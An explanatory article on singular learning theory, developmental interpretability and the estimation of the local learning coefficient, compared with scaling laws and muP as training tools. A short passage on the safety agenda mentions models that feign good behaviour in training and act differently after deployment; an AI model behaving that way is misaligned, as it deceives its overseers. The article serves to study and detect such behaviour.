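# Could singular learning theory and developmental interpretability become tools for steering AI training?

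## What are singular learning theory and developmental interpretability?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that deals with models in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over roughly two decades, with neural networks in mind from the start. Developmental interpretability is a newer research programme that applies SLT to AI. Its researchers study neural networks during training to find out when and how their internal structure forms, mainly to improve AI safety. But good measurements of training are useful to anyone who trains models. Developers already routinely use scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and computing budget) and muP (a way of scaling a network so that settings tuned on a small model also suit a large one), and they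 might one day use measurements from SLT too.

### Training, in a model with two parameters

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Training a network means choosing those numbers. The engineer picks a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the training data, and then runs gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the parameters that lowers the loss fastest. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of data, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent. The training program periodically saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint.

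Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and multiplies its input by u + v, and the right answer is to multiply by 3. Then u = 1, v = 2 is a perfect solution, and so is u = 10, v = −7. If we plot the loss as a height above the (u, v) plane, it forms a straight valley whose floor is the line u + v = 3. Gradient descent from u = 0, v = 0 ends at u = 1.5, v = 1.5. From u = 5, v = 0 it ends at u = 4, v = −1. These two checkpoints have different parameters but compute the same function.

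Bayesian learning starts with a probability for every parameter setting, rather than choosing one pair, and revises those probabilities as data come in. The revised distribution is called the posterior. Here the posterior looks like a ridge along the valley floor. More data make the ridge thinner but never shorter, because no observation gives any information about the difference between u and v.

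Textbook statistics assumes that this doesn't happen. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician who brought SLT to AI safety, explains that different parameters must give different models, and any tiny change to the parameters must change the model. Under those conditions, the posterior shrinks towards a single point in a bell shape. Models that meet both conditions are called "regular", and the standard theorems don't cover the rest, which are called "singular".

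### Why neural networks are singular

Networks of virtually any architecture are singular, as *The Loss Kernel* (2025) notes. One reason is that many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out does not change the network's behavior. Murfet, Wei and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) that simple layered ReLU networks have this kind of freedom at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

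If the amount of freedom were the same everywhere, SLT would hardly be worth the trouble. In the toy model, one could replace u + v with a single parameter and use the textbook theory. Murfet concedes the same about the ReLU rescaling, which he calls boring. SLT is interesting because the amount of freedom differs from point to point. If the toy model instead multiplies its input by u × v, and the right answer is 0, the perfect solutions are the two axes, u = 0 and v = 0. At most points on them, only one direction is free. At the origin, where the axes cross, either parameter can move, but not both at once. That crossing is a singularity in the geometer's sense, and no relabelling of the parameters removes it.

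In a real network, how freely the weights can change without affecting the loss depends on what the network is computing. Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders of the research programme, gave an example in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. If a ReLU unit's input is always negative, the unit always outputs zero, and its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output. A solution that leaves the unit idle therefore has more free directions than one that relies on it. This means the geometry of the loss carries information about the algorithm the network is using.

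Suppose a roomy valley has a slightly worse loss than a cramped one. With little data, most of the posterior's probability lies over the roomy valley. As data accumulate, the difference in loss matters more, until at some critical amount of data the probability moves to the cramped valley. This switch is a Bayesian phase transition, and regular models have nothing like it.

### Two measurements

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters near a solution. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes it as the effective number of parameter directions that the data fix. In simple cases the LLC is half that count, so it is one half for the u + v model and one for a regular two-parameter model. A low value means that the data leave the parameters a lot of freedom and that the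 solution is simple in SLT's sense. A researcher who measures the LLC at successive checkpoints can see the network's solution become more or less complex, sometimes while the loss barely changes. The LLC doesn't show which ability or circuit is responsible.

A susceptibility is the rate at which an observable's average over the posterior changes when the training data shift slightly. The observable is a function of the parameters that the researcher chooses to track, such as the loss on a set of arithmetic problems. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) traces the word "susceptibility" to physics, where it describes how a material's magnetization responds to an external magnetic field.

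In the first toy model, replacing one per cent of the data with examples in which the right multiplier is 4 instead of 3 raises the average of u + v by 0.01. It does not change the average of u − v, and no reweighting of the data can. A researcher can therefore use susceptibilities to find which data drive which property of the model, and which properties the data cannot change. Because susceptibilities are rates, they hold for small shifts in the data but may be misleading about large ones.

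In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) give two reasons for averaging over a posterior instead of using the loss at the checkpoint. First, they expect a network's internal workings to be reflected in how the loss changes around the checkpoint, which an average over the neighbourhood picks up. Second, one can calculate how such an average responds to a change in the data without retraining the model.

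Watanabe's theory describes a posterior that changes as data accumulate, whereas a training run follows a single path through the loss landscape. To apply the theory to training, practitioners treat the neighbourhood of one checkpoint as a small Bayesian model, which *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the "local Bayesian model". Nobody has proved that the path of gradient descent mirrors Bayesian learning. Murfet said so on AXRP in 2024, and Wang and Murfet still listed the correspondence as a hypothesis in January 2026. It is therefore safer to speak of a developmental stage, a period of training in which a particular structure forms, and to leave open whether it reflects a Bayesian phase transition.

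The post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* makes a sharper criticism, using the example of a small network with 256 parameters whose task is to output zero. The exact theory assigns this network a learning coefficient of 64. The post calculates that this value would appear only with astronomically large amounts of data, and that the measured value is much lower at any realistic amount. It argues that singularities are therefore not the main source of slack in real networks. The post still describes the measured number as sound and useful. That seems reasonable, since a measuring tool can work even when the explanation of why it works is incomplete.

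### From Watanabe's theory to a safety programme

For years almost nobody outside Watanabe's circle used SLT to study deep learning, and Murfet and colleagues noted in 2020 that it had made little headway there. Murfet had trained as an algebraic geometer. AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws persuaded him that deep learning had real scientific content. He picked up Watanabe's book, decided its thesis could not be true, and put it away, but eventually came back to it. When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel later asked him what SLT could do for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend, he first answered that it was no use.

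By the middle of 2023 he had changed his mind. He had sketched an analogy with developmental biology, where biologists understand an organism by following the key steps of its growth from an embryo. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) turned this analogy into a research agenda. Murfet was one of its four authors, and it appeared on 12 July, after the first summit on SLT and alignment.

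The modest aim of *Towards Developmental Interpretability* is to detect when a network's structure changes during training and trace the change to particular weights, so that researchers know when and where to apply other safety tools. The ambitious aim is to catch dangerous capabilities or misaligned values as they form, and then intervene or stop the run. The post lists several ways this could fail. Few important structures may form in distinct transitions. Transitions might also be too frequent to sort through, each might involve most of the network, or studying them might not be enough to understand the finished model. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who later reviewed the post, found the agenda unusually interesting but doubted that it should centre on transitions. She would have centred it on generalization, meaning how a model behaves on inputs it never saw in training.

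Hoogland's talk also describes the safety problem as one of generalization. Two models can behave identically throughout training and then differently after deployment. The worrying case is a model that only feigns good behaviour. If behavioural tests can't tell the two models apart, researchers have to examine their internal structure, preferably before it becomes fixed.

In October 2023, members of the group announced Timaeus, a research organization built around the agenda. In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus researchers had joined with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form a nonprofit called Sequent. Its founders then learned that a formal-verification startup already had that name, and they changed theirs to Resolution two weeks after the launch. Geoffrey Irving, one of the founders, said the new name alludes among other things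 to "resolution of singularities", a technique from algebraic geometry. SLT is now one part of a wider research portfolio at Resolution, which also includes game theory and the supervision of very capable models. The organization aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

### Spillover, and three uses of a measurement

Training-practice spillover is the use of a method developed for safety research to make ordinary AI training cheaper, more predictable or more effective. For example, a measurement that leads a safety researcher to halt a run because a deceptive habit is forming could also show an engineer which data a model no longer needs. The two uses overlap because, as Hoogland's talk explains, alignment techniques are in practice ordinary deep learning techniques with different data. Training a model to predict the next word of internet text gives it general abilities,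 and training it the same way on examples of helpful conduct counts as safety training. A method that shows how a given piece of data affects a model will therefore be useful for both.

How much spillover to expect depends on whether people can use a measurement to describe, predict, or steer a training run. It is easy to credit a method with more than it has been shown to do.

Researchers describe a training run by going back over its saved checkpoints and working out what happened. Murfet's example on AXRP is a language model of about three million parameters whose training went through four or five stages, mostly invisible in the loss curve. A description is credible when it matches structure that someone has found by other means. Because the run is already over, the analysis doesn't need to be fast or cheap, but it also can't change that model.

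A prediction has to be made before the outcome is known, so matching a bend in the LLC curve to a new ability afterwards is only description. Scaling laws can predict overall loss, but Hoogland points out that performance on any particular benchmark is much harder to predict. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an outside summary of the field, lists predicting when dangerous capabilities emerge among the programme's goals. The fair test is to record the forecast in advance and compare it with one based on a signal that takes less compute to measure, such as the loss curve.

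Steering means changing a training run in response to the measurement, for example by altering the data, adjusting a setting or stopping early. Showing that steering works requires training again, with and without the change. Wang and Murfet did this with a small language model, reweighting its training data to speed up or delay the formation of an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow again. They call the method patterning. Wang and colleagues then applied it to a model with nine billion parameters, its first use beyond small models and synthetic tasks.

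Going from describing a model to steering it takes little extra mathematics. Wang and colleagues collect their susceptibilities in a table that shows which data drive which behaviour, and the same table can be used in reverse to find the change in data that should produce a chosen behaviour. Steering is harder in practice, because the predicted effect has to hold up when a model is actually retrained, and it has to be worth the effort of measurement. SLT might supply what Resolution's founding statement calls the knobs of training, but somebody would still have to choose the settings by deciding which behaviour to ask for.

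## How did scaling laws and muP become training tools?

Before training a large language model, an engineer has to decide how big to make it, how much text to train it on, and how large a step gradient descent should take. A bad choice can waste weeks of computing, and training the full model several times to compare options costs too much. Scaling laws and muP let engineers make these choices by experimenting on small models. They are a good comparison for SLT because both started as research and became an ordinary part of planning a training run. Like SLT, muP grew out of mathematical theory, in its case a series of papers about infinitely wide networks.

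### Splitting the budget between parameters and text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a fixed number of operations, doubling the number of parameters therefore halves the amount of text the model can be trained on.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when text was plentiful, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. They found similar laws for the amount of text and for compute, and used them to work out how best to split compute between model size and text. They advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make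 the model about five times as large and use only twice as much text.

Developers did roughly this. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same amount of text, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on slightly less.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question by training over 400 models. One of their three methods used nine compute budgets. For each budget, they trained models of different sizes on as much text as the budget allowed and plotted the final loss against size. The points formed a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text. The bottom of the curve marks the best size for that budget.

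Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a curve through the nine best sizes to get a rule for larger budgets. The best model size grows as compute to the power 0.49, and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.51, so the two should grow at nearly the same rate. By Kaplan's exponents, a hundred times the compute should go to a model 29 times larger, trained on 3.5 times as much text. By Hoffmann's, both should be roughly ten times larger.

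Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step. Engineers usually lower it gradually over a run, following a schedule, and Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model. But a model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this is part of why the earlier fit favoured larger models. They also trained bigger models, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million parameters.

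They tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher. That budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine, and their fits put the best model size at 40 to 70 billion parameters. They gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took much less compute to run. The comparison is imperfect because the team also changed the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) and had only these two runs at that scale.

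Chinchilla's ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers now use far more. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) counts 257 base models. Among conventional models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median is about 1,040 tokens per parameter. This is probably because Chinchilla's ratio minimizes the loss for a given training budget without accounting for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users saves money by training a smaller model for much longer.

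The underlying law is still useful to such a company. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss at any combination of size and text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have. The other two terms are the added loss from having too few parameters and from having too little text. A developer who wants a small model can use a formula like this to estimate how much the smaller size will raise the loss and how much extra text would make up for it.

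### Keeping the best learning rate in place

With the standard setup, the best learning rate for a small model can't simply be reused on a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a simple image classifier at widths from 256 to 8,192, where width is the number of units in a layer. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten across these widths. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network performed very badly or failed to train.

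Their smallest example, a network with one input, n hidden units and one output, shows why. Unit i multiplies the input by a weight uᵢ, and the output is the sum of the units' results, each multiplied by a weight vᵢ. The output is therefore the input times the sum of the products vᵢuᵢ. In the standard setup, the weights start with random signs, the uᵢ at about 1 in size and the vᵢ at about 1/√n. The products partly cancel, so the output starts at a moderate size whatever the width n.

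The first training step adds a multiple of uᵢ to each vᵢ. The output now includes a multiple of the sum of the uᵢ². Squares can't cancel, and their sum is about n, so the same learning rate changes the output of a 10,000-unit network a hundred times as much as that of a 100-unit network.

Dividing the learning rate by the width would fix this, but it would slow the training of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. At a given learning rate, a training step changes the embeddings by about the same amount at any width, so a rate low enough for the output layer of a very wide model would hardly change them.

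muP gives each kind of layer its own scaling instead. In the example, it starts the output weights at about 1/n, divides their learning rate by n, and multiplies the learning rate of the input weights by n. Every layer then learns at a similar pace at any width, and the best overall learning rate stays roughly where it was.

Engineers still have to search for that rate, but they can search on a small model and copy the result to the large one, a procedure called muTransfer. For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, Yang and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter model. With the best combination, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. When they copied settings from the small model without muP, training diverged.

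They then tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 using a 40-million-parameter stand-in, made by cutting the width from 4,096 to 256. The validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and the model roughly matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Some of this gain may not come from muP, because the rerun mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions, and the muP model trained at higher numerical precision.

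Settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout, transfer poorly under muP because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model.

### How developers choose a learning rate now

muTransfer has a rival that applies the idea of scaling laws to the learning rate itself. The developer finds the best rate for several small models, fits a formula, and extrapolates. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company did this for XS.2, a coding model. XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 3 billion out of 33 billion. The team trained models of four smaller sizes with six learning rates and five amounts of text, and arrived at

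best learning rate = 10^4.488 × N^(−0.4639) × D^(−0.2661)

where N counts only the active parameters. After an adjustment for batch size, the formula gave about 0.00055, and Poolside used 0.0005 to be safe. The formula didn't have to stretch far in model size, since the largest test model already had 2.2 billion active parameters. But the tests used at most 480 billion tokens and XS.2 trained on more than 30 trillion, over sixty times as many.

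In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with a fitted learning rate and once with muTransfer. The fitted rate gave better benchmark results at both sizes.

However, their formula looks quite different from Poolside's. The exponent for model size is −0.22 instead of −0.46, and for text it is −0.35 instead of −0.27. The two groups used different data, optimizers and batch sizes, any of which could matter. For example, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) shows that the best learning rate falls with more text if the batch size stays fixed, but rises if the developer scales the batch size too. A developer can borrow another group's procedure, but probably has to redo the fit.

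### Four tests

The field has no agreed checklist for when a research measurement has become an engineering tool. The following four tests are this reference's own way of comparing SLT with its two predecessors:

1. The measurement is cheap beside the training run.
2. What engineers learn on a small model holds on a large one.
3. The result bears on a setting that engineers control.
4. Using it lowers loss or cost by an amount that others can reproduce.

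On cost, muP does well when the target model is large. For the GPT-3 model, Yang and colleagues ran 350 trials on 4 billion tokens each and 117 on 16 billion. The final run used 300 billion tokens. Since compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the share spent on tuning was

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ÷ (6.7 billion × 300 billion)

or about 7%. For BERT-large, the search cost about as much as training the model once. That is a bargain only in comparison with running all 256 trials at full size. The stand-in doesn't have to grow with the target, though, so the share shrinks as models get larger. An SLT measurement made on the large model itself lacks this advantage.

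Fitting a scaling law can take more compute. If Poolside's model sizes and token counts roughly doubled at each step, its experiments took up to a quarter as much compute as the final XS.2 run. The company can spread that compute over later models if the formula still applies to them.

Kaplan's scaling laws are a warning about the second test. They fitted the data closely over many orders of magnitude, but for two years they led developers to build models that were too large for their compute budgets. A good fit on small models therefore isn't enough, and someone has to train a large one to check. For patterning, the equivalent would be to find data weights on a small model and show that they also work on a large one.

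Both precedents easily pass the third test, because model size, amount of text and learning rate are all numbers that engineers set before a run. Susceptibilities could pass it too, because they bear on the mix of training data, which engineers also choose. But no setting in a training program directly raises or lowers the LLC.

Chinchilla's result has held up well under outside scrutiny. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the original data and challenged the published confidence intervals, one of which ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts used in the fits were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%. When they repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts, the best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter.

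muP's record on the fourth test is more mixed. Researchers have built on it successfully: *Don't be lazy* (2025) extends the method to depth, the number of layers, and reports a compute saving of 11.8% over ordinary muP for models with 1.9 billion parameters. But *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), which deals with models trained on records of user activity, reports a stable learning rate without the lower loss. muP cut the drift in the best rate by more than half, yet the standard setup had the lower loss at every size. What others can reproduce most dependably is the saving on the search.

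That saving may not require all of muP. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) traces most of muP's benefit to the embedding layer, which learns too slowly in wide models under the standard setup. Raising that layer's learning rate alone made hyperparameters transfer almost as well under the standard setup as under muP.

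## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and how is it estimated?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) has an exact definition, but nobody can compute it exactly for an ordinary neural network. Researchers estimate it by random sampling, and the result depends on settings they have to choose. Scaling laws and muP, by contrast, work with quantities that engineers can read off directly, such as loss, width and number of tokens.

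### The volume of near-optimal parameters

Take a checkpoint at a minimum of the loss and pick a small tolerance, ε. Some nearby parameter settings have a loss within ε of the minimum, and together they fill a volume V(ε). The LLC, λ, is the power that describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance falls:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, arrived at this definition by taking Watanabe's learning coefficient, which covers the whole parameter space, and restricting it to the neighbourhood of one solution.

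Suppose the loss is u² + v². The parameter settings with loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. With d parameters, they form a d-dimensional ball whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Every regular model has this value because its loss is approximately quadratic in every direction near the minimum.

Now let the loss be (u + v)². This is the first toy model with a right answer of 0 instead of 3. The settings whose loss is within the tolerance ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0. The size of the neighbourhood fixes the strip's length, and its width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2.

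A loss of u⁴ is much flatter near its minimum than a loss of u². It stays below ε when u is between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. In general, a direction in which the loss rises as u^(2k) adds 1/(2k) to λ, a rule that *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) applies to individual directions in a network. Directions that the data constrain only weakly therefore add less than 1/2 each, so the LLC can be smaller than half the number of constrained directions.

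Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the disc 10,000-fold, the strip 100-fold and the quartic interval 10-fold. Lau and colleagues also note that each time the tolerance halves, it takes λ more bits to specify the parameters.

The full formula has one more factor, (−log ε)^(m−1), where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the three cases above, m is 1, so the factor equals 1. In the model that multiplies its input by u × v, where the correct output is always 0, the LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the two axes, but m is 2 where they cross. The crossing therefore has more near-optimal volume around it than other points on the axes, by a factor that grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks.

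The LLC does not depend on how steep a valley is. Losses of u² and 100u² have the same λ, because steepness only affects the constant c. Smooth relabellings of the parameters, such as rescaling ReLU weights, therefore leave the LLC unchanged, although they change many older measures of flatness. But steepness can matter a lot when data are limited.

A low LLC means that a solution is simple for a particular model, but the function it computes may still be complex. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived one-parameter model that blends two functions, w⁸ × f₁ + (1 − w⁸) × f₂, where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. Around w = 0, the model computes the lookup table, and small changes in w have almost no effect, so the LLC is only 1/16. Around w = 1, it computes the identity, and the LLC is 1/2, even though the identity is the simpler function. They think simpler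 functions probably do have lower LLCs in real networks, but this is a conjecture.

### Why a lower coefficient wins at equal loss

In Bayesian learning with n data points, the posterior gives each parameter setting a weight proportional to e^(−nL), where L is its loss. A setting whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum therefore counts for little. The total weight around a solution is roughly the weight at the minimum times the volume of settings within 1/n of it, which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

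F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss at the solution, and the formula omits terms that grow more slowly than log n. A lower free energy means a higher probability.

If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient is more probable, and its advantage grows with the amount of data. With coefficients of 10 and 12 and a thousand data points, the ratio of their probabilities is about 1,000², or a million to one. Wang and Murfet follow Watanabe in calling this effect internal model selection.

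When the losses differ, the loss term eventually outweighs the λ log n term because n grows faster than log n. Suppose the first solution has λ = 10 and the second has λ = 20 but a loss lower by 0.01. The first has more of the posterior probability until 0.01n = 10 log n, at about 9,100 data points. The posterior then shifts to the second solution, a change called a Bayesian phase transition.

In this formula, n is the number of data points, not training time. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the free energy to identify which solution the posterior favours for a given dataset, and attributes the timing of a network's move from one solution to another to the dynamics of the optimizer.

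### The estimator

The LLC is known exactly for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers models with two parameters. For larger models, researchers use some version of the estimator by Lau and colleagues, which has five steps.

1. **Localize.** Add a penalty of (γ/2) × (distance from the checkpoint)², which keeps the sampled parameters close by. The number γ is the localization strength.
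2. **Temper.** Multiply the loss by an inverse temperature β, normally 1/log n, which flattens the posterior. The probability of a parameter setting w is now proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), where w* is the checkpoint.
3. **Sample.** Start at the checkpoint and run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters by η/2 times the downhill slope of nβL plus the penalty, using a small batch of data, and then adds random noise with variance η. The number η is the step size.
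4. **Average.** Throw away the early steps, take the mean loss over the rest, and subtract the loss at the checkpoint.
5. **Rescale.** Multiply the result by nβ.

In short:

estimated λ = nβ × (mean sampled loss − loss at the checkpoint)

If the data constrain the parameters tightly, the noise raises the loss a lot and the estimate is high. When localization is weak, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) in a direction where the loss rises as u², and 1/(4nβ) where it rises as u⁴. Multiplying by nβ rescales these to 1/2 and 1/4, which match the volume definition.

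The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe's theorem that the average of nL at this temperature matches the free energy in its leading terms. With a million data points, nβ is about 72,000. The theorem doesn't quite cover the estimator, because it requires a neighbourhood with a sharp boundary and the penalty doesn't impose one. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the result still equals the LLC for suitable values of γ, and leave the proof to future work.

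### How the estimate depends on temperature

For a quadratic loss we can work out the answer by hand. Let the loss in one direction be (h/2)x², where x is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. The localized, tempered posterior is then a bell curve with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average excess loss is h/2 times this variance, and multiplying by nβ gives

½ × s/(1 + s), where s = nβh/γ

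The estimate for the whole model is the sum of this expression over all directions. A direction with large s adds nearly a half, as it should, but one with small s adds almost nothing, even though the loss also rises in that direction.

Take a model with three directions in which s is 100, 1 and 0.01. The true LLC is 3/2, because all three are curved. The estimate is half of 0.990 + 0.5 + 0.010, or 0.75. Changing the temperature gives:

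| Inverse temperature | s in the three directions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times lower | 1, 0.01, 0.0001 | 0.255 |
| As above | 100, 1, 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 100 times higher | 10,000, 100, 1 | 1.245 |
| 10,000 times higher | 1,000,000, 10,000, 100 | 1.495 |

In practice, the LLC estimate is a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds γ/(nβ). Making γ a hundred times larger has the same effect as making β a hundred times smaller. The estimate therefore means little without its settings, and comparisons between checkpoints are fair only if the settings stay the same.

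Practitioners don't always use the textbook temperature either. For a language model with 3.3 million parameters, Lau and colleagues set γ to 100 and β to 1/log 100, where the 100 in β is their training batch size.

### Choosing the settings

Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. The three-direction example shows why it is hard to choose. With γ = 1, once the step size passes a limit of 4/101 (about 0.04), each step in the steepest direction overshoots by more than the last and the values diverge. At half that limit the run looks normal, but the steepest direction contributes twice what it should. At a tenth of the limit the excess falls to 11%, but the flattest direction takes about 500 steps to settle, compared with five for the steepest. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) states more generally that SGLD-based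 estimates are probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size.

If the step size is too large, the loss spikes or the program returns an error value instead of a number. If it is too small for the length of the run, the sampled loss is still rising slowly when the run ends, and the estimate is too low. Lau and colleagues run the sampler until the loss levels off, and in their main experiments they discard the first 90% of the steps.

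They also recommend a numerical check. A related sampling method accepts or rejects each step using an acceptance probability that penalizes numerical error. One can compute the same probability for SGLD steps without rejecting any, and they aim for an average of 0.90 to 0.95. Their appendix says to increase the step size when the average is below that range, which looks like a mistake, since a low average is a sign that the steps are too large.

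The right localization strength, γ, depends on the loss landscape. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) says the sampler should cover a region wide enough to capture the minimum but not its neighbours. If γ is too small, the sampler can drift to a region with lower loss than the checkpoint, making the estimate negative, which a true LLC can't be. The estimate also turns negative when the checkpoint isn't near a minimum. If γ is too large, the penalty outweighs the loss and the estimate falls towards zero.

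Raising the inverse temperature makes the estimate reflect finer detail in the loss landscape, but it also makes the scaled loss steeper in every direction, so the sampler has to take smaller steps and run for longer.

Settings that work for one network may not suit another. In tests by Lau and colleagues, networks with a thousand parameters needed a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps, while networks with 100 million needed 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps. They suggest that muP might one day remove the need to retune. *Measuring Dead Directions* reports mixed results for a small network. With settings fixed beforehand, the estimate for the whole model was 157 ± 57. A separately restricted sampler gave 147 ± 2 for one block of the network, but for a single inactive unit the estimate was negative and no setting could fix it.

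### Checking the estimates against known answers

Deep linear networks are the main test bed. They multiply the input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear operations such as ReLUs in between. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but its loss has a complicated set of minima, and mathematicians have worked out the learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates closely followed the theoretical values for networks with up to 100 million parameters. But the theoretical values are for the lowest LLC among all the minima, and they measured the LLC at randomly chosen ones.

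Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, closed this gap by generating minima where they could calculate the exact LLC. They compared five samplers. On networks with 10 million parameters, plain SGLD's average error came close to zero only at step sizes where a large share of the runs failed numerically. RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size to each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also ranked solutions more accurately, which is what matters when following the LLC through training.

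Another practical advantage of RMSProp-SGLD is that it fails visibly when its step size is too large, returning error values or estimates far above d/2, the maximum possible LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that SGLD can return plausible but inaccurate estimates for a small language model, with no obvious warning.

For ordinary networks the true LLC is unknown, so the evidence that the estimates are right is indirect. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated LLC was lower and test accuracy was higher, even though the training loss usually reached zero whatever the settings. Engineers can therefore shift the LLC indirectly through settings they already control. In this experiment, however, they could have identified the better settings from test accuracy alone.

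### Why does SGLD work here?

Nobody has a full explanation. Existing proofs that SGLD gives correct samples generally assume that the slope of the loss grows at most linearly with distance from the minimum. This holds for a quadratic bowl, but Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that it fails for linear networks with more than one layer, whose loss is a polynomial of degree four or higher.

Other theorems show that a simpler version of SGLD, which uses the full dataset at each step, diverges on such losses. On the loss u⁴, for example, noise will eventually carry the sampler so far from the minimum that the steep slope makes it overshoot. It then lands farther out on the other side, where the slope is even steeper.

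The runaway can take a very long time to begin. With a million data points, the usual temperature and a step size of 10⁻⁷, sampled values of u are typically around 0.06, and the runaway begins near 12. A run of 50,000 steps that starts at the minimum will not reach that value. This is probably part of why short local runs are safe, but a real network has millions of interacting directions, and the argument doesn't show that the sampler explores them in the right proportions. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it a central open problem to work out which region the sampler effectively covers.

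*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that at small learning rates, noise pulls SGLD along the set of minima towards its more singular parts, and that the pull grows without limit as SGLD approaches them. This might help explain why noisy training finds solutions that generalize. It could also make estimates of the local learning coefficient too low, because a sampler that starts at one solution may drift towards a more singular one. The result doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because it requires smoother functions.

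### The finite-data objection

Even with a perfect sampler, the free energy formula may be inaccurate for large networks. It describes what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity while the number of parameters stays fixed, and large networks are nowhere near that limit. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob, who has used the estimator in his own research, argues that the errors at realistic amounts of data could be enormous, and that in the worst case the amount of data needed to guarantee that the formula holds grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

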